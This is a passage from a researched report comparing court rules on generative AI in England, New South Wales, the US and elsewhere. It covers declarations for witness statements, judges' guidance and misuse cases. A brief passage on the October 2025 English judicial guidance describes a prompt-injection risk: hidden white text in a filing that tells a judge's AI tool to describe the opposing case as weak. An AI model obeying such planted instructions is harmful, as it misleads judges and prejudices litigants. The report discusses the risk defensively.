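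The group treated evidence differently from lawyers' arguments because a witness statement should contain what the witness remembers, as far as possible in the witness's own words. It proposed that trial witness statements carry a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" it. The New South Wales practice note uses nearly the same verbs. Experts may have good reasons to use AI, so they would only have to explain what they had used and how. In a survey cited in the interim report, 20% of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in that role.

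The Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* summarises the 15 recommendations in the final report, which followed at the end of October 2026. The report recommends that the rule committee draft a practice direction explaining lawyers' existing duties and the sanctions for breaking them. Witnesses of fact should declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. Experts should declare where it has, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. The working group rejected a general declaration for claims and written arguments, and a general requirement for lawyers to name their AI tools. According to Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, the group also decided against making parties apply for permission to use AI, which differs from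 the approach in New South Wales.

The three approaches compare as follows.

| | New South Wales practice note | Judge Arteaga's order | Civil Justice Council's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lawyers, litigants in person and experts in all Supreme Court and Local Court cases | Lawyers and litigants in person, in one judge's cases | Lawyers, witnesses and experts in civil cases |
| AI declaration for arguments | Not as such, but the confirmation of citations reveals it | Yes, with the portions, the tool and its use | No |
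| Verification duty | Confirm in the document that citations exist, are accurate and are relevant | Certify every citation | Existing duties, restated in a practice direction |
| Witnesses | No AI-written or AI-rephrased content; a declaration in every statement | Same duties as for any other filing | Declare that AI did not generate or influence the content |
| Experts | Permission first, then a full record | Same duties as for any other filing | A declaration where AI generated or influenced the content |
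| Penalty | None listed | Fines, referral to the state bar, or any other sanction | Existing sanctions, with guidance on using them |

The English proposals seem to fit poorly with *Ayinde*, in which the High Court called guidance insufficient. The working group would leave lawyers mainly to their regulators, which it asked to consider joint guidance and better training. A practice direction would bind even lawyers who never read their regulator's website, but it would mostly restate duties they already have. In the proposals' defence, the High Court complained about enforcement, not about gaps in the duties, and a lawyer who ignores one text may well ignore another. On that view, compliance depends mostly on regulators and supervisors, and a practice direction helps mainly by leaving lawyers no excuse.

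The proposals have a good chance of becoming binding. Birss, who chaired the working group, became Master of the Rolls on 1 November 2026, days after the report came out. He can now make practice directions for the civil courts if the Lord Chancellor agrees.

### What counts as influence

Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the working group wanted to focus on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". This is sensible, because a list of banned products would be out of date within months. But it makes much of the rule depend on the word "influenced", which is hard to apply in some ordinary situations. The word may have come from the consultation, where respondents worried that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence".

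The interim report treats transcription as an administrative use of AI, like spell-checking, that nobody needs to declare. But software that transcribes a solicitor's interview might also tidy the witness's speech, turning "I think it was Tuesday, or maybe Wednesday" into "It was Tuesday". The solicitor only asked for a transcript, but the witness now sounds certain. If the result is what matters, AI has influenced the content, and a declaration that it had not would be false. The solicitor would discover the change only by listening to the recording, and the interim report notes that no rule requires lawyers to check automatic transcripts.

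A witness might write her own account in poor English and ask a chatbot to correct it. If the facts stay the same, she could reasonably say that AI has not affected the substance. But the working group wants the declaration so that witnesses give evidence in their own words, and the corrected words would no longer be hers. The October wording leaves this point open, whereas the February proposal would have settled it by listing rephrasing, as New South Wales does.

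The hardest case is the use of AI before a statement is written. For example, a man who fell down a staircase might ask a chatbot what usually matters in such claims, and it mentions lighting and handrails. He then writes the statement himself and says a good deal about the lighting. AI generated none of it, but it influenced what he chose to include. A solicitor's questions would have had much the same effect, and witnesses don't have to declare those. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that the proposal could cover even routine preparation and research. In a large commercial case, solicitors may well use AI to summarise thousands of emails before they interview anybody. If that counts as influence, few witnesses in such cases could honestly sign the declaration.

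New South Wales allows the use of AI for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting. The English rule committee could adopt the same exception and name rephrasing as a prohibited use. This would make the declaration narrower and easier to sign truthfully. However, a witness whose evidence a chatbot had shaped during preparation could also sign it, so the committee would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

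In February the working group wanted the lawyer to make the declaration in most civil courts, but in the final version the witness makes it. A witness knows whether she used a chatbot, but not necessarily what her solicitor's software did to the notes of her interview. It would be safest for both to sign, each about their own use of AI.

### Cases that tested the rules in 2026

The Civil Justice Council's proposals cover only civil cases, but the English criminal courts had to deal with AI and witnesses first.

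A rape trial at Lewes Crown Court stopped after an investigation of the complainant's phone showed that AI had produced documents for her as she prepared for court. English law forbids training witnesses in their evidence, and the trial judge decided that the defendant could no longer have a fair trial. The prosecution appealed, and the Court of Appeal reversed the decision and ordered a retrial. *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* (So, 2026) sets out Lady Justice May's reasoning. Coaching by a person usually happens in private, and nobody can reconstruct what was said, but here a full record of the AI's suggestions existed, so the lawyers could show it to the jury or agree a summary. The police had also recorded the complainant's main evidence soon after she reported the offence, and even the trial judge considered that evidence uncontaminated.

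May's solution is better than stopping the trial, but it is hard on witnesses. The record came to light through a search of a complainant's phone, which So quotes as "broad and intrusive", and other defendants will now ask for similar searches. A declaration modelled on the civil proposals would not have helped, because it covers the written statement and not how a witness prepares for cross-examination. The court suggested that police chiefs, prosecutors and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee consider how to regulate AI in criminal cases, and said this was unlikely to be an isolated example.

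The second case was worse because the person using AI was a police officer. In *R v Gibson*, decided in September 2026, a man had pleaded guilty to inflicting serious injury, threatening someone with a blade and damaging property, and received 44 months in prison. The officer had used Microsoft Copilot to produce the victim's personal statement, which tells the sentencing judge how the crime affected her. According to *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026), the officer, who wanted the statement "to make a judge or reader weep", uploaded the transcript of her interview and asked for a statement that would put the offence in a higher sentencing category.

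The Court of Appeal called this "deplorable" and said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. It also held that the statement had not increased the sentence, so the appeal failed on that point. The sentencing judge had recognised the text as rhetoric and relied on only two facts, both of which the victim had mentioned in her interview: the attacker wore a balaclava, and she was afraid he meant to kill her. The force took the officer off frontline duties, and he is under investigation over this and other cases.

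Dolan and Hill, both barristers, argue that the officer corrupted the evidence and that AI was only the means. They are partly right, since an officer could have written the same statement by hand, but Copilot made it quick enough to do routinely. Copilot also kept the prompt, which revealed what he intended. *Gibson* also shows the weakness of a declaration that only the witness signs. The victim could have signed one in good faith, since the officer had written the prompt.

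Without waiting for a new rule, a UK judge has told expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI. So (2026) reported the instruction in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* on 9 November, ten days after news of the final report. It matches the Civil Justice Council's recommendation. Some coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, have written directions for their own courts on AI-generated submissions. Dolan and Hill reproduce an example and would like guidance for the whole judiciary. Until the rule committee acts, English practice on AI is developing one judge at a time, much as American practice did in 2023.

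### People without lawyers

The Civil Justice Council's working group excluded litigants in person from its study because its task was to consider lawyers' use of AI. Consultees raised the subject anyway, and the final report recommends that the Council and the rule committee consider guidance for these litigants "as a matter of urgency". The New South Wales practice note already covers litigants in person and lawyers in the same words.

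The New South Wales ban on using AI to rephrase witness statements applies to everyone, but it can be unfair to people who cannot afford a solicitor. A solicitor may turn a client's confused account into a clear witness statement, provided that it stays faithful to what the client said. Someone without a solicitor who asks a chatbot to do the same breaks the rule, even if the chatbot changes nothing of substance. The ban protects evidence from distortion, but it has little effect on represented witnesses and may leave unrepresented ones with statements that judges cannot follow.

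The verification duty is also harder for litigants in person to meet. The National Archives publishes English judgments online for free, so anybody who knows this can check whether a case exists. In a 2023 tax appeal that the High Court describes in *Ayinde*, a woman relied on nine tribunal decisions, all fake, which she said had come from a friend in a solicitor's office. When the tribunal told her it could not find them, she asked how it could be sure the tax authority's cases were genuine. She had not heard of the websites where the tribunal had looked. New South Wales also requires checking whether a real case is relevant, which takes legal training that a litigant in person does not have.

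One reply is that a fabricated citation does the same damage whoever files it. The opponent pays a lawyer to look for the case, and the judge has less time for other litigants. Looking up a case name on a free website is a small burden. This is a good argument for requiring everyone to check that their cases exist, but a much weaker one for requiring litigants in person to certify that each case is relevant.

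Judges can also hold everyone to the same duty but vary the penalty, as English judges largely do. In January 2025 a High Court judge reluctantly decided not to summon two litigants in person for contempt after they cited a non-existent appeal decision, because he doubted that anyone could prove they knew it was fake. In *Ayinde* the court accepted the apology of the businessman who had done his own AI research and concentrated on his solicitor. The judge who struck out the former solicitor's appeal that spring stressed his legal background. This leniency is fair, but a person deciding whether to trust a chatbot cannot know about it in advance, and the next judge need not be as patient.

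The October 2025 guidance for English judges recognises that a chatbot may be the only help some litigants receive. If a judge suspects that a litigant has used one, it is appropriate to ask about it, ask what checks the person made, and explain that they are responsible for what they file. This approach is humane, but it applies only once the document is in front of the judge. The interim report considered whether requiring a declaration of AI use might warn the court earlier, but did not reach a conclusion. It noted that people could ignore the requirement, and that courts should not discourage something that helps people bring their cases.

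A declaration of AI use makes more sense for litigants in person than for lawyers. A judge can assume that a lawyer has a professional duty to check and something to lose, but cannot assume either about a litigant in person. A judge who knew that a chatbot wrote the argument would know to look up the cases before relying on them, and a box on the court form could include the warning and a link to the free database. Even Grossman, Grimm and Brown would let courts ask people without lawyers whether they used AI.

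Birss has suggested a simpler measure, a limit of perhaps five pages for litigants without lawyers to explain their case, with as many supporting documents as they like. According to Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, he told a conference of legal regulators in the autumn that chatbots are worse than a real lawyer, but that many people who use them would never have seen one. He thought that these litigants often explained their cases more clearly and made more relevant points than they would have alone, but that their filings were too long. One had recently filed a 300-page skeleton argument, the outline that a party gives the judge before a hearing.

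A page limit works however the text was written, so courts don't have to define or detect AI, and litigants don't have to disclose using it. Litigants can also comply easily, since a chatbot can shorten an argument as easily as it can pad one. A limit would not stop fabricated citations, though a judge can check the cases in five pages far faster than those in 300. Some litigants would also move the excess into the supporting documents. England's highest courts already have page limits, and Birss asked why the lower courts, where most people without lawyers end up, have none. "I think there's something to be done there," he said, "and I propose to do it."

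## Rules for judges' own use of AI, 2023 to 2026

Birss was also the English judiciary's lead judge for AI, which made him responsible for how judges use it. A judge who relies on a chatbot can make the same mistakes as a lawyer, but with fewer safeguards. An opponent reads a lawyer's brief before the court acts on it, whereas a court order takes effect at once. Courts can fine lawyers or report them to a regulator, but those penalties were not written for judges. Most courts have responded with bench guidance, and a few have made binding rules.

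### Three versions of the English guidance

Senior judges in England and Wales published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2023) on 12 December 2023. They replaced it with a second version (2025) on 14 April 2025 and a third (2025) that October. The guidance applies to judges, their clerks and other support staff, and anyone can read it online.

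| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | Assume any AI tool could make it public | Assume any public AI tool could make it public | Same as April |
| A private AI tool for judges | None yet | Microsoft's Copilot Chat, on judges' devices | Not mentioned |
| Choosing a secure tool | Use a paid subscription if you have one | Same | Advice on subscriptions removed; check that the tool is secure |
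| Reading the evidence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Judges "must always read the underlying documents" |
| A litigant who seems to have used a chatbot | Ask what checks they made | Also tell them they are responsible for what they file | Same as April |
| Instructions hidden in documents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Warning added |
| Legal research and analysis with AI | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended; check final material against authoritative sources |
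| Telling the parties that AI was used | Not generally required | Not generally required | Not generally required |

The arrival of Microsoft's Copilot Chat explains most of the April revision. The first version had told judges to distrust every AI tool until one was built for the courts. Copilot Chat was not designed for courts, but it kept what judges typed inside the judiciary's own account, so the drafters limited the warning to public tools. The revised text was not entirely consistent. It described data in Copilot Chat as secure, but it also applied all its other advice to Copilot Chat, including an unqualified instruction not to enter private or confidential information. This left it unclear whether a judge could use Copilot Chat to summarise a sealed witness statement.

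The April guidance also expanded the glossary from six terms to 13 and added that a chatbot's training data may be selective or out of date. It described more administrative uses, such as summarising meetings and sorting emails by priority.

In October the drafters removed the section on Copilot Chat without explaining why. They also dropped the advice to use paid subscriptions, which earlier versions had described as generally more secure. The new version instead required judges to make sure for themselves that a tool was secure before using it, which few are equipped to do.

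The most important addition is the duty to read the underlying documents. All three versions allow judges to use AI to summarise long texts if they take care that the summary is accurate. A judge could have met that condition by checking a few passages against the original, but the October version rules this out by stating that AI "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". Summaries therefore save less time, since the judge must read everything anyway.

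The guidance warns of hidden instructions in what it calls white text, such as white letters on a white page. Human readers can't see the words, but software can read them. A litigant could use them to tell a judge's AI tool to describe the other side's case as weak. Judges who read the document themselves would at least have their own impression to compare with the tool's summary.

The drafters named no event that prompted the October changes. EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* places them after several immigration cases in which lawyers cited judgments that did not exist, one of them invented by ChatGPT. The *Ayinde* judgment had also come out that June. These cases probably explain the new warnings that wrong answers "are not infrequent" and that a chatbot may invent the sources it cites. They do not obviously explain the duty to read the documents,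 which concerns judges' own habits. That duty was already in a text dated 8 October, about two weeks before two American judges publicly admitted that AI had contributed to faulty orders, so their admissions did not prompt it.

The official announcement, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), omits the main changes. It mentions the longer glossary and the advice on reporting data leaks, which had been in the guidance since 2023, but not the duty to read the documents or the removal of Copilot Chat. The judiciary could avoid this by publishing each revision with its changes marked, as it did when it turned the disclosure pilot into a permanent direction.

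All three versions of the guidance contain the same sentence, "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That was a fair description in December 2023, but the chatbots available in October 2025 reasoned far better, and a judge who had tried one might reasonably have doubted the rest of the advice. A more durable reason for judges not to hand over legal analysis is that the law gives the decision to them. The guidance already makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name, so its advice did not need to depend on how good the software was.

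### The position statement of October 2026

The guidance advises individual judges on using AI but does not settle which tools the courts should buy or how to test them. These questions became more pressing when the Ministry of Justice announced a trial of AI assistants for Crown Court judges. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the assistants would analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial. The judges' guidance still listed legal research as a task not recommended for AI.

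On 9 October 2026 Birss issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It is for senior judges who work with the ministry and HMCTS on adopting AI. It describes the judiciary's approach as "cautious but positive" and says AI should support judges' decisions but not replace them. AI may not determine the outcome of a case or take over the assessment of evidence, and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work.

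Before the statement, judges and staff ran a series of pilots using AI for lower-risk work such as transcription, redaction, chronologies and rewriting text in accessible language. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the statement as saying that the pilots also tested how reliable the tools were, how much human checking they needed and how they handled sensitive material. Courts seldom tested earlier technologies this way before adopting them. If the judiciary published the pilots' error rates, judges could see which tasks need the closest checking, and courts elsewhere could use the results.

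Judges may now use only approved AI tools for judicial purposes. An approved tool must keep its data in the UK, have enterprise-grade data protection, and have no access to the web. The last condition stops a tool from sending a judge's question to a search engine, but it also means the tool cannot use a recent judgment unless someone supplies it. Judges will therefore still have to find and check the law elsewhere.

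A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI assesses each new product or use for legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection problems before it can proceed. The group also gives people a way to raise concerns, and the Judicial College provides training, as Scottish Legal News reports. Judges therefore control approval even where the ministry supplies the software, so the government, a frequent litigant, does not choose their research tools. Ministers seem to accept this. Levitt (2025), a justice minister, began *Courts*, a written answer to a question about safeguards for AI, by saying that the independent judiciary had its own procedures and policies.

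The statement and the guidance now seem to differ on public chatbots. The October 2025 guidance still tells judges to disable chat history in public chatbots that allow it, such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini, which suggests that judges may use them with care. The statement allows only approved tools, and the public versions of those chatbots search the web. The statement describes the two texts as complementary, but a judge who read only the guidance could unknowingly break the newer policy.

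### Two American orders withdrawn in 2025

The risks became clear in the summer of 2025, when two US federal judges issued rulings with serious errors within three weeks of each other.

On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a claim that the drug company CorMedix had misled investors. Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to him with a list of errors in his opinion. Grassley (2025), a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, summarises them: the opinion attributed quotations to the defendants that they denied making, quoted words that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and got the outcomes of some cases wrong. The lawyers did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals withdrew the opinion and filed a corrected one on 19 August (Konnath, 2025, *NJ Judge Files Corrected Version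 Of Error-Filled Opinion*), again refusing to dismiss the claim.

On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in a teachers' union's case against state officials. Such an order stops a party from acting until the court can hold a fuller hearing. Between them, Wingate's order and another judge's ruling misquoted state law, named people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The state's lawyers asked Wingate to clarify or correct his order, and he replaced it on 23 July. He removed the original from public view and later called the mistakes "clerical".

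Neither judge publicly blamed AI until after Grassley wrote to both on 6 October. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, against both the judge's policy and the law school's. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US court rulings* (Reuters, 2025) reports that neither draft went through its chambers' usual review. Wingate described the order as an early draft that should never have reached the public record.

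The judges blamed human error, which is largely fair, since a normal check of the citations would have caught the invented quotations. But their controls were also weak. Neals had banned generative AI for research and drafting but had only told his staff so in person. He now has a written ban that covers clerks and interns, according to Fox News. Wingate had a review process, but somebody could bypass it by posting a file too early. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must attach printed copies of the cited cases to the final draft. Wingate's remedy should work better, because it catches errors however they arose, whereas a ban depends on people obeying it even if they see nothing wrong with AI. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who uses AI and has written rules for her own chambers, makes the same point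 in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Law students now arrive having learned to write with these tools, and may assume that judges permit them.

Wingate's decision to remove the faulty order is harder to defend, because outsiders can learn little from judges' mistakes if the judges remove them from the record. The public could see the order only because a party had attached a copy to a later motion. Wingate explained that people without lawyers might cite it by mistake, which is a real risk, but the court could have dealt with that by stamping the order as withdrawn and leaving it on the record.

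### Federal guidance and New York's policy

On 31 July 2025 the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which runs the federal judiciary's administration, sent every federal court interim guidance on AI written by a task force of judges, court managers and technical staff. The guidance consists of suggestions, and the Judicial Conference had not adopted it.

Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), a letter to Senator Grassley, summarises the federal judiciary's interim guidance on AI. The guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI and recommends extreme caution when using it for novel legal questions. Users should verify all output independently, and they remain accountable for it. Judges should consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. Courts should consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools. The judiciary's task force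 is working on a more permanent policy.

The federal judiciary declined to publish its guidance, according to Bloomberg Government, so litigants know it mainly through the letter to a senator. English judges publish theirs expressly to promote public confidence. Federal judges seem to gain little from secrecy, since the summary contains nothing sensitive. A litigant who suspects that a judge has used AI badly cannot check the judge's conduct against the unpublished guidance.

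In a speech reported in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley asked every federal judge, the Administrative Office and the Judicial Conference to go further and adopt formal measures. His inquiry had produced useful admissions that the courts had not volunteered. But a few months later, letters from state politicians got a chapter removed from the judges' science manual. When courts do not investigate their own mistakes, politicians have a good reason to do so, and they may not always choose their targets as well as Grassley did.

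New York's state courts went further than the federal courts in October 2025, when an interim policy took effect that binds all their judges and employees. According to the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), judges and staff may use only generative AI programs that the courts' technology division has approved, both on court devices and for court work on their own devices. Everyone with computer access must take initial and regular training in responsible use. Anyone who uses AI must check that the result is accurate and free of unfair bias.

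The first list of approved programs included ChatGPT, although the policy warns that public programs may expose confidential information and calls general-purpose programs unsuitable for legal research or writing. The committee, aware of the problem, said that the courts could reconsider ChatGPT once everybody had Copilot Chat, a private tool it was testing with more than 200 judges and employees in a two-month pilot. Most of the early feedback was positive, but the evaluations of cameras and remote hearings showed that users' approval is not a measure of accuracy.

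The policy says that approval means a program is technically safe, not that it suits a particular task, so a supervisor can still forbid some uses of an approved program. This distinction is sensible, but somebody has to know which tasks a program does well. James Bryan Williams argues in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) that no one does. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, studied the state's AI rules and found that they repeatedly call for evidence that does not exist, such as error rates, and substitute training, checklists and human review.

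Williams cites research in which general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law wrongly, while commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which supports his complaint. The studies tested particular tools at one time, and they did not record how serious the errors were or how likely a reviewer was to catch them. Judges deciding how closely to check a summary need that information about the tool they are using.

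### How many judges use AI

In a recent survey that Williams cites, more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded said they used at least one AI tool, and 30% said they used AI for legal research. A rule against AI in legal research would therefore affect a substantial number of judges. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, and some who use it may have preferred not to say so. "At least one AI tool" may also include features of an ordinary legal database, so the survey does not establish that most federal judges use chatbots.

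UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published a broader survey in 2024 of 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other justice-system workers in 96 countries. Some 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for their work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training on AI. The survey averaged about six answers per country, too few to draw firm conclusions about any one country, and it mixed lawyers with judges. Still, the gap between use and guidance is wide enough that it would probably show up in a better sample too.

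### Binding rules in California, Brazil, Colombia and India

Several judiciaries have made rules that judges must follow. California's applies to courts as institutions. Rule 10.430 of its court rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and required courts that did not prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by 15 December 2025. Hill (2025) explains in *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* that the rule covers court staff for any purpose, but judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. A separate advisory standard covers judges when they decide cases. The binding rule therefore does not cover the work where AI could do the most harm to a litigant. The likely reason is judicial independence, since an administrative body that tells judges how to reach decisions comes close to influencing the decisions.

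Brazil's National Council of Justice, whose resolutions bind almost every court in the country, adopted a resolution on AI in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Brazilian courts were already building their own software to sort their enormous caseloads, so the council dealt mainly with how courts develop and register AI models. It discouraged using AI in criminal cases, particularly to suggest decisions.

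The council replaced this text in March 2025 with Resolution 615, which also covers generative AI. The resolution sorts AI systems by risk and prohibits some, including those whose results people cannot review and those that use personality or behaviour to predict whether someone will offend. Judges may use generative AI as an aid but remain responsible for their decisions. A judge who uses it to help draft a ruling can choose whether to say so in the text, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

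Colombia's guidelines grew out of a court case. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena ruled that an autistic child's family should not have to pay fees for his treatment. The judgment included the judge's questions to ChatGPT and its answers. In ruling T-323 of August 2024, the Constitutional Court found no breach of the right to due process, because the judge had used ChatGPT after reaching and explaining his decision. But it also held that judges who use such tools must disclose this and check the results, and it ordered the body that administers the judiciary to produce guidelines, which followed in December 2024.

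The court's distinction between using AI before and after a decision is reasonable in principle but hard to enforce. The Colombian judge included his questions to the chatbot in his judgment, but the judgment did not show whether he had asked them before or after deciding, and a judge may sincerely believe that a chatbot only confirmed a view already formed. Still, the Constitutional Court could examine the judge's use of AI only because he had disclosed it. English judges generally do not have to describe their preparatory work, so appeal courts will rarely have the same opportunity.

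In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, issued one of the strictest policies. It covers judges, staff, clerks and interns in the district courts, which the High Court supervises. They may use only approved tools, and may never use AI to reach a finding, order or judgment. Each court must keep a detailed record of every use of AI, including the tool and how a person checked the output. Anyone who breaks the policy may face disciplinary action. The policy does not cover the High Court's own judges, whose decisions bind the district courts.

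International bodies have issued guidelines that do not bind judges. In December 2025 UNESCO published guidelines for courts and tribunals built around 15 principles, and the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted guidelines on generative AI for courts. These are most likely to help judiciaries that have no policy yet, which seemed to be most of those in UNESCO's survey. Judges in the European Union also have to consider the AI Act, which is binding legislation.

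### Who checks that judges comply

Nearly all of these texts make the judge responsible and require a person to verify AI output. They differ more in what happens when someone ignores them than in their principles.

| Text | Binding on judges? | Who could discover a breach |
|---|---|---|
| English guidance, 2025 | No | A party who notices an error |
| English position statement, 2026 | Sets policy for judicial leaders | Steering group, if someone raises a concern |
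| US federal interim guidance, 2025 | No | A party who notices an error |
| New York interim policy, 2025 | Yes | Supervisors, or a party who notices an error |
| Brazil's Resolution 615, 2025 | Yes | The court, from its automatic records |
| Colombian rules, 2024 | The constitutional ruling is binding | Parties and higher courts, if the judge discloses the use |
| Kerala policy, 2025 | Yes, on district courts | The High Court, from each court's records |

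Appeals and motions from the parties are the main check on judges' use of AI almost everywhere. They worked fairly well in New Jersey and Mississippi, where lawyers noticed the errors and the judges replaced the rulings within weeks. But in both cases the mistakes were visible, and the lawyers had time to look for them. A tenant without a lawyer may not know how to check whether a quoted precedent exists.

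Williams separates errors in a text from errors of omission. Anyone can look up an invented case, but the only way to find out whether a summary left out an important fact is to redo the work. Suppose a judge asks an AI tool to summarise 400 pages of medical evidence, and the summary omits the one doctor who disagreed. The judgment may read well and contain no false statement. An appeal lawyer might notice that the judge never mentioned the doctor, but judges often leave out evidence that did not persuade them. The English duty to read the underlying documents is meant to prevent this problem, but no one can tell from a judgment whether the judge complied.

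Someone has to suspect misconduct before filing a complaint about a judge's conduct. CorMedix's lawyers described the errors without mentioning AI, and the judge explained them only when Senator Grassley asked. The Administrative Office told Grassley that it does not systematically track, at the national level, even the cases in which judges act against litigants over AI-related errors.

Automatic records are the most promising alternative. With them, a court could draw a random sample of the judgments that involved AI and check the citations and summaries against the file. Over time it could also compare how often appeals succeeded against judgments prepared with and without AI, although judges might use AI more in certain kinds of case, which could skew the comparison. That would be better evidence than any of the surveys. Records that staff write by hand, as Kerala's policy appears to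 allow, are less reliable, because staff can easily write that someone verified the output when no one did.

Judges have reasonable objections to keeping records of their AI use. Losing parties might demand to see the records and appeal whenever AI had played even a minor part. Prompts could also reveal a judge's provisional thoughts, which courts traditionally keep private so that judges can change their minds. Brazil's compromise answers most of these objections, because the court keeps the record while the judge decides whether to mention AI in the ruling. Judicial independence is also a reason for senior judges, rather than ministers, to read the records. It is a weaker reason to keep no records, since higher courts already routinely review judges' work.

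Even a good log covers only the tools that a court controls. A clerk who pastes a draft into a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no record in the court's system, and Neals's intern used ChatGPT despite a ban. To catch errors from such use, courts still depend on someone reading the cited cases before the order goes out.

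## How fast the guidance came and whether it changed behaviour

English judges received their first guidance on AI on 12 December 2023, 377 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The table gives the equivalent lag for other technologies, in months or years where the dates are less exact. A binding rule here means any text that court users must follow, so a practice direction or standing order can be both the first guidance and the first binding rule.

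| Technology and courts | Starting point | First guidance | First revision | First binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, England | Portable cameras, about 1900 | None | None | Statute, 1925 (25 years) |
| Tape recorders, England | MPs' debate, 14 May 1981 | 19 November 1981 (6 months) | New wording by 2015 | Statute, 1981 |
| Cameras, US federal civil courts | Media petition, 1983 | Pilot approved, 1990 (7 years) | 1996 (13 years) | Left to each circuit |
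| Scientific evidence, US federal courts | Official report, 1990 | 1994 (4 years) | 2000 (10 years) | Supreme Court ruling, 1993 (3 years) |
| Electronic documents, England | About 2000 | October 2005 (5 years) | October 2010 (10 years) | Same text as first guidance |
| Expert evidence, English criminal courts | MPs' concerns, March 2005 | 2014 (9 years) | Renumbered only | Same text; ministers refused a statute |
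| Live text from court, England | First permission, 14 December 2010 | 20 December 2010 (6 days) | 14 December 2011 (1 year) | Formal rule by 2014 (within 4 years) |
| Jurors' online searches, England | No recorded date | November 2012 | By April 2015 | Practice direction, by April 2015 |
| Machine-made evidence, US federal courts | FBI face searches, 2011 | February 2023 (12 years) | December 2025 (14 years) | None |
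| Remote hearings, England | Business as usual, 16 March 2020 | 19 March 2020 (3 days) | 26 March 2020 (10 days) | 25 March 2020 (9 days) |
| Generative AI, US federal courts | ChatGPT's release | 30 May 2023 (181 days) | 8 June 2023 (190 days) | Same text, for one judge's cases; no national rule |
| Generative AI, Federal Court of Canada | ChatGPT's release | 20 December 2023 (385 days) | 7 May 2024 (524 days) | Same text as first guidance |
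| Generative AI, New South Wales Supreme Court | ChatGPT's release | November 2024 (24 months) | January 2025 (26 months) | In force February 2025 (26 months) |
| Generative AI, England | ChatGPT's release | 12 December 2023 (377 days), for judges | 14 April 2025 (866 days) | None for lawyers; recommended October 2026 (47 months) |

These dates suggest that judges have become much quicker to issue their first guidance on a new technology. It took them four to seven years for cameras in federal courts, scientific evidence and electronic documents, but only days for Twitter and remote hearings, and six months to two years for generative AI. The main exception is machine-made evidence. The FBI had been running facial recognition searches for about 12 years before federal judges got an introduction to AI. Judges probably react faster to a problem they can see, such as a reporter typing in court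 or a brief full of invented cases, than to evidence that looks like any other exhibit.

Binding rules have not sped up in the same way. How long they take depends mainly on who has to agree. A chief justice or a single judge who can act alone often makes the first text binding, as in Canada's Federal Court. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which can bind the courts by itself, had a resolution on AI 27 months before ChatGPT's release. Where a committee or a minister also has a say, rules can take years. English civil courts still had only a recommendation for a practice direction on AI 47 months after ChatGPT's release. Parliament acted within days in March 2020, but that was an emergency.

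Formal rules on fabricated citations have started to appear in North America. Ontario's civil procedure rules now require every written argument to include a certificate that its authorities are authentic, whether or not anyone used AI (Zheng, 2026, *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a technical paper on legal AI, describes a Texas proposal under which anyone who signs a filing would vouch for its citations, quotations and accounts of past rulings.

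The lags are less precise than they look because they depend on the chosen starting point. The six days for Twitter run from the first hearing where a judge allowed it, but the public had been using Twitter for several years by then. The English lag on AI also gets shorter with a later starting point. The earliest decision about invented authorities in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the main public database of such decisions, is an Australian appeal of 8 May 2023. The lag is 218 days from that decision and 199 days from the *New York Times* story about *Mata*.

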